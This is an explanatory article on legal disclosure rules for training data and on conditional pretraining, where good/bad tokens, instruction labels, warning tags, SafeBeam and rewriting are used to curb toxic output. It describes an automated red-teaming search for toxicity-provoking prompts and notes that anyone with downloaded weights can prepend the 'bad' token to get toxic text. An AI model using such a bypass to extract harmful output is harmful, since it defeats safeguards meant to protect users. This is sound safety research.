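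The AI Act also requires more detailed technical documentation. SpringLex's *Annex 11* lists what it must cover, including curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering, and measures for detecting unsuitable data sources. The regulator can ask to see this document, but the public can't. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The public summary may therefore be the only required account of filtering for most models that anyone can download, even though safeguards added later are easiest to remove from those models.

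The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with safety measures. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Companies that sign agree to keep those risks at an acceptable level throughout a model's life and to define who within the company is responsible for managing them.

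The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists filtering training data among the code's examples of suitable measures, alongside changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A company could therefore rely on post-training if it judged that enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company that doesn't sign the code can show in other ways that it complies with the law. The code gives companies more reason to filter out knowledge of weapons than pornography or insults, which are less likely to count as systemic risks.

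California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post on their websites a summary of their training data, including whether and why they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified it. A developer can comply even if it ignored every safety label, and can truthfully say it cleaned the data even if it only removed duplicates.

Laws on child sexual abuse material go further by restricting what people may possess. Knowingly possessing such material is a federal crime in the United States, and Britain and EU countries also prohibit possession. LAION published only links, so a developer who downloaded the pictures could end up storing illegal files that LAION did not distribute.

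A developer who learns that a dataset contains child sexual abuse images can't lawfully keep them for training. But US law doesn't impose a general duty to search training data for them. Online services must report apparent abuse material once they know about it, but the reporting law explicitly doesn't require them to look for it. These laws also didn't require anyone to use LAION's sexual-content score.

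## Can a model learn from the labels without losing the data?

A developer who wants harmful text in the training data but not in the model's output can use conditional training, which shows the model the labels. Rewriting the harmful passages is another way to avoid the loss of text that comes with filtering.

### How conditional training works

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe the method in detail in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split each document into segments, such as sentences. A classifier gives each segment a reward R, which is higher for better text. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that the segment is toxic. They then put a "good" token before every segment whose reward reaches a threshold t, and a "bad" token before the rest.

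Training adjusts the model to maximize an objective. Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, x is a document made of segments x₁ to xₙ, and cᵢ is the control token for segment xᵢ.

| Method | Objective for one document |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | log π(x) |
| Filtering | log π(x) if the average reward of the segments is above t, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ) |

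Take a document of three sentences, with invented scores and a threshold at a toxicity of 0.25 (so t = −0.25).

| Segment | Toxicity | Control token |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: The council met on Tuesday. | 0.01 | good |
| x₂: Only an idiot would back the new road. | 0.90 | bad |
| x₃: The council votes again next week. | 0.02 | good |

Ordinary training maximises log π(x₁) + log π(x₂ | x₁) + log π(x₃ | x₁, x₂), so the model learns that an insult (x₂) is normal after council news. Filtering sets the document's objective to 0 because its average toxicity of 0.31 is over the limit, so the model learns nothing from any of the three sentences. Conditional training maximises log π(good, x₁, bad, x₂, good, x₃), so the model learns from all three sentences, but it learns the insult as something that follows a "bad" token.

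For a single segment, an ordinary model learns a mixture of both kinds of text:

π(x) = π(good) π(x | good) + π(bad) π(x | bad)

Conditional training teaches the model to distinguish text labelled "good" from text labelled "bad". When the developer puts "good" before a prompt, the model should write only the kind of text it learned to associate with that label. But the model has also learned to predict the labels, so after a few sentences it could produce a "bad" token and continue with abusive text. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero while the model wrote. For computer code, they blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each line, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

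### Attribute tokens in 2020

The idea is older than its use in pretraining for safety. CTRL, a language model from 2019, had control tokens for the source of a text, such as Wikipedia. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to toxicity in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They further trained GPT-2, which was already pretrained, on web documents, some of which began with a token for "toxic" or "nontoxic". They then put the "nontoxic" token before about 100,000 prompts and had the model continue each one 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

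| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 48% | 88% |
| Further training with attribute tokens | 44% | 84% |
| Further training on non-toxic text only | 23% | 59% |

On this evidence, the tokens were hardly worth using. Further training on clean text, which is a form of filtering, worked much better. But the tokens may have come too late, because GPT-2 had already learned from 40 gigabytes of web text without them, and the extra training covered only about 150,000 documents.

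### Using the tokens from the start

Korbak and colleagues added the tokens from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The tasks were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information such as email addresses, and write Python code that follows the language's style guide. The researchers compared ordinary training with filtering, conditional training and three other objectives that reward good text or penalise bad text.

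To measure toxicity, they generated 4,096 passages from each model and scored them with Detoxify, the classifier that had labelled the training data. The average score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about a thirteenth as high. As in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, using the same classifier for both jobs makes the method look more effective than it is.

Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a far larger model. Filtering did worst of all the methods on this measure for personal information and code. The researchers trained the filtered models on several passes over the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

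They also trained the finished models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average scores differ by little.

| Pretraining | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Conditional training also slightly beat ordinary training on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. On a programming test, however, it did worse than both ordinary training and filtering. Overall, conditional training kept most of the ordinary model's abilities, but its lead over filtering on GLUE was about one point at most.

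Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a token. This made the model's predictions slightly more like GPT-3's and barely affected its safety. They suspect that ordinary text, which has no such tokens, is unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged text.

To test whether timing matters, they took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% through training and added labels only for the remainder. These models always scored worse than the one trained with labels throughout, and the gap was larger when fewer labelled tokens remained. For personal information, the model with labels from the start scored 0.0013, against 0.0018 for the one that got them halfway. This supports the explanation that Gehman and colleagues introduced their tokens too late.

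The result is weaker evidence about the post-training that chatbots get today. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the approach behind many chatbots, but left it out because they couldn't get it to match simpler fine-tuning. Nobody has compared conditional training with a process as extensive as Meta's safety training for Llama 2.

They also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke toxic replies from each model, over ten rounds. The worst prompts it found for each model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional model. Scores were still rising after the tenth round for every method, so more rounds would presumably have found worse prompts.

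### Scores, written instructions and filtering

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested similar labels at NVIDIA in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, using larger models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They cut the training text into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective. Only 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or more.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the label. One puts a short score before the sample, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for clean ones. The other uses a plain sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." In both versions, they labelled 90% of the toxic samples. They left samples that scored between 0.1 and 0.5 unlabelled, along with some of the clean ones, so about 79% of the text had no label in the score version and about 65% had none in the sentence version. For the filtered model, they replaced the toxic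 samples with clean ones, which kept the amount of text constant.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. "With label" means the researchers put the non-toxic label before the prompt.

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters, no label | 1.3 billion parameters, with label | 8.3 billion parameters, no label | 8.3 billion parameters, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | – | 35% | – |
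| Filtering | 31% | – | 28% | – |
| Score | 34% | 16% | – | – |
| Written instruction | 34% | 14% | 30% | 11% |

Both methods were far better than filtering when the prompt included the label. Without it, they lost most of their benefit and were slightly worse than filtering. A stricter filter narrowed but didn't close the gap. For the smallest model, with 357 million parameters, lowering the filter's threshold to 0.35 cut the figure from 36% to 23%, while the written instruction cut it to 15%.

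The team also tried showing the model the classifier's exact score, such as 0.67, instead of one of two fixed values. This reduced the chance of toxic output by only 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed values. The exact scores take dozens of slightly different values, so the model may have too few examples of each to learn from. A developer with LAION-style scores would therefore still have to choose a threshold, even without deleting any data.

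Labelling did not reduce accuracy on five standard tests by more than about 1%. Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise offensive text from a few examples, since preserving this ability is a main argument for keeping toxic data. At 8.3 billion parameters, the filtered model scored 61.0, the instructed model 61.7 and the ordinary model 54.7, where guessing would score 50. So keeping the toxic samples gave almost no advantage once the team had replaced the samples the filter removed. But the smaller models mostly scored between 50 and 55, which is so close to guessing that their results are weak evidence either way.

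### What happens when the label is missing

Most people who use a model won't type a control token, so if a method works only with one, someone else has to add it. The method may also make the model worse for anyone who leaves the token out.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) measured this with web addresses instead of safety labels, putting each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model that saw an address on every page throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests given without addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without them.

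Their solution, called MeCo, removes the addresses for the last 10% of training. This raised the average to 56.7%, which an ordinary model reached only with 50% more text (240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion). Mixing in 10% of pages without addresses throughout training worked almost as well, at 56.4%. The penalty is therefore avoidable, and Korbak and colleagues' 1% of untagged sentences seems to be a smaller version of the same fix.

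Gao and colleagues could then steer the model by starting the prompt with a web address. Using en.wikipedia.org made its output less toxic than an ordinary model's. 4chan's address lowered its score on a common-sense test from 54.7% to 53.6%, while a trivia site's address raised it to 60.9%. Even invented addresses helped. Unlike classifier scores, the addresses take no extra work to collect.

Safety labels are unlikely to bring the same gain in ability. Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well as using the real one, so the model seems to benefit from knowing which pages belong together. But a "good" or "bad" token sorts the web into only two groups. When Gao and colleagues used just the ending of the address, such as "org", the average dropped to 56.2%.

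Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a case where labels do harm. They created an artificial language with five levels of grammar and two possible sets of rules at each level, which gives 32 grammars. A label could reveal the choice of rules at none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sentences had labels. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish it grammatically.

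| Levels revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Models that had relied on detailed labels failed when given only a few symbols, because they hadn't learned to infer the grammar from so few. With a longer opening, they mostly matched or outperformed the model without labels. In ordinary use, the danger would come from a short request with no control token.

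A two-valued safety label resembles the one-level case in the table, where the loss on short openings was less than one percentage point and well within the variation between trials. The result is therefore more reason for caution about detailed labels, such as separate tokens for fourteen kinds of harm, than about "good" and "bad". Real prompts also contain more clues than strings from an artificial grammar.

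### Warning tags and safer search

Maini and colleagues changed the method so that users don't have to type anything. They inserted their warning tag at random positions in pages graded as harmful, equal to 5% of the page's length, and never put it in safe pages. The model learned to expect the tag in the middle of harmful text. The developer can therefore check how likely the model is to produce the tag next, and treat a high probability as a sign of harmful text.

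A procedure called SafeBeam uses the warning tag to steer the model's output. It tracks several candidate continuations at once. At each step it discards the half most likely to lead to the tag and keeps the most probable of the rest. After ordinary mathematics training, the model complied with 20.0% of harmful requests without tags, and with 8.4% when tags and SafeBeam were used. When the tag was added only during later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, which again favours starting early.

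SafeBeam slows the model down, since in tests the model had to develop ten candidates for each answer. SafeBeam also works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how early the interventions should start. The team overlaps with Maini's, so this isn't an independent check. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe pages only. They introduced the tags, rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

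With SafeBeam, the models that saw tags from the start were generally the safest. With ordinary writing, the base models did best when the new material arrived after 20% or 60% of training, and the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe. Models that got the new material earlier also saw more of it in total. Sam and colleagues argue that the extra material can't fully explain the results, because more of it didn't always make a model safer.

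Starting early caused no measured loss of ability. The model with tags and rewrites throughout averaged 37.2% over seven tests, compared with 36.1% for the safe-only model. Most of the difference came from trivia questions, where the first scored 12.7% and the second 6.0%. With SafeBeam, however, models that had the tags from early on refused slightly more harmless requests.

### Rewriting harmful text

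A label leaves the harmful wording in the data, while rewriting replaces it. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) used both on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text that includes many books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. They added a content warning to mildly harmful passages and rewrote the worst ones.

They had good reasons not to delete text. Digitised historical text is much scarcer than web pages, and filters made for the modern web misclassify it. An existing toxicity classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and to words such as "fear" and "army". In one newspaper collection, "bitch" always referred to a female animal, so a list of obscene words would have removed notices about dogs.

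The researchers therefore built their own classifier, which grades text from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, such as racism. A language model, Llama 3.1, graded two million samples to supply the training examples. To check the model's grades, the researchers compared them with their own on only 15 passages.

Maini and colleagues added their rewritten material in steps, which shows how much each kind helped their models stay safe after mathematics training.

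| Pretraining data | Harmful requests met after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages (grades 1 to 3) | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals made from grades 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Each addition helped. But a language model wrote all the new text, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from preserving the original information and how much came from training on many examples of careful, disapproving prose. Refusals and moral lessons also closely resemble post-training data, though here they appear earlier in training.

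The evidence that rewriting preserves facts is weak. On trivia questions, the model trained on raw web text scored 35.2%, the model trained on only the safest pages scored 34.6%, and the model with rewritten pages scored 33.0%, so rewriting didn't recover the few answers lost through deletion. Average scores over nine general tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for every version, so neither rewriting nor deletion did general damage.

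### What the labels still get wrong

Conditional training handles text wrongly labelled "bad" better than filtering does, because the text stays in the data. A model can still learn medicine from a mislabelled medical page. But it also learns that such pages are bad, and may avoid writing like them when asked for good text. If a classifier mistakes African American English for abuse, as some do, a model asked for "good" text could avoid that dialect. Korbak and colleagues don't report results by dialect. Neither do Prabhumoye and colleagues, though they acknowledge that Perspective's biases could affect their method.

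False negatives are no easier to deal with than before. Suppose 3% of sentences are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The harmful share of the text labelled "good" is then

0.03 × 0.2 / (0.03 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.995) ≈ 0.6%

A model that perfectly imitates its "good" text would produce harmful sentences as often as they occur in that text, and a model trained on the same data after filtering would do the same. Conditional training lets the developer reduce this rate by choosing a much stricter threshold, because harmless text wrongly labelled "bad" stays in the training data. Korbak and colleagues seem to have done this. Their threshold appears to correspond to only a 0.056% probability of toxicity, so many of the sentences labelled "bad" were probably harmless.

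Language models used as judges can make strange mistakes. Maini and colleagues tested a version of Llama on a page about a student's robotic sunglasses, which joked about a "massive glowing ball" in the sky. The model graded the page 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. They used a combination of other models for their final grades, but it also rated safe pages as more harmful than they were.

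### Who controls the token

A conditional model keeps everything it learned from harmful text, and the "bad" token gives direct access to it. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the toxic label before a prompt would get toxic text. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the "good" token to every request and block the "bad" one. Someone who downloads the model can use the "bad" token instead, or leave both out.

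This makes the method a reasonable choice for insults and other offensive text, but a poor one for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Filtering keeps a model from learning that knowledge at all. None of these teams tested conditional training on such knowledge, and a token marking text as dangerous might make that knowledge easier to find.

Compute is a smaller obstacle. Korbak and colleagues argue that a classifier can be much smaller than the model it labels data for, so labelling adds little compute, and filtering needs the same labels anyway. Prabhumoye and colleagues set aside 48 of every 2,048 tokens for labels, about 2% of the training text. Labelling with a large language model takes much more compute. When Gao and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model write a short topic for each page, it took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as pretraining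 their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Rewriting the pages would take even more, since the model has to produce whole pages instead of a few words.

The labels in public datasets don't fit the method perfectly, either. Korbak and colleagues found that the method worked much better with a token for each sentence than with one for each document. RedPajama-V2's two safety labels describe whole pages, so a developer who wanted sentence labels would have to compute them.

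### Which large models use it?

The clearest case is PaLM 2, a language model Google released in 2023. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google used a fixed version of Perspective to create control tokens for part of the pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues mention PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the text.

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) suggests a possible side effect. It compared PaLM 2's own safety ratings with Perspective's scores on 12,700 passages and found them correlated. The paper conjectures that PaLM 2's errors in rating harmful text came from Perspective. But the ratings it studied came with the model's answers and may have had nothing to do with the control tokens.

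For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, Meta and Google reported using filtering, post-training or both instead. Sam and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most models in commercial use still depend on post-training for their safety. Their models and Maini's are research models with 1.7 billion parameters, so they aren't evidence of wider use.

No developer seems to have explained publicly why it doesn't use conditional training, but the experiments suggest possible reasons. Most of the benefit depends on a token that users won't supply, so the company would have to add it to every prompt. It may prefer to add an ordinary instruction, which its chatbot can already follow. Developers also can't tell from the published work how much the tokens would add to modern post-training. Gao and colleagues say they didn't study how the two interact.

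Some developers may use the method without saying so. A special control token would normally appear in the published vocabulary of a downloadable model, where anyone could notice it, but a label written in ordinary words, like the NVIDIA team's instructions, would add nothing to that vocabulary.
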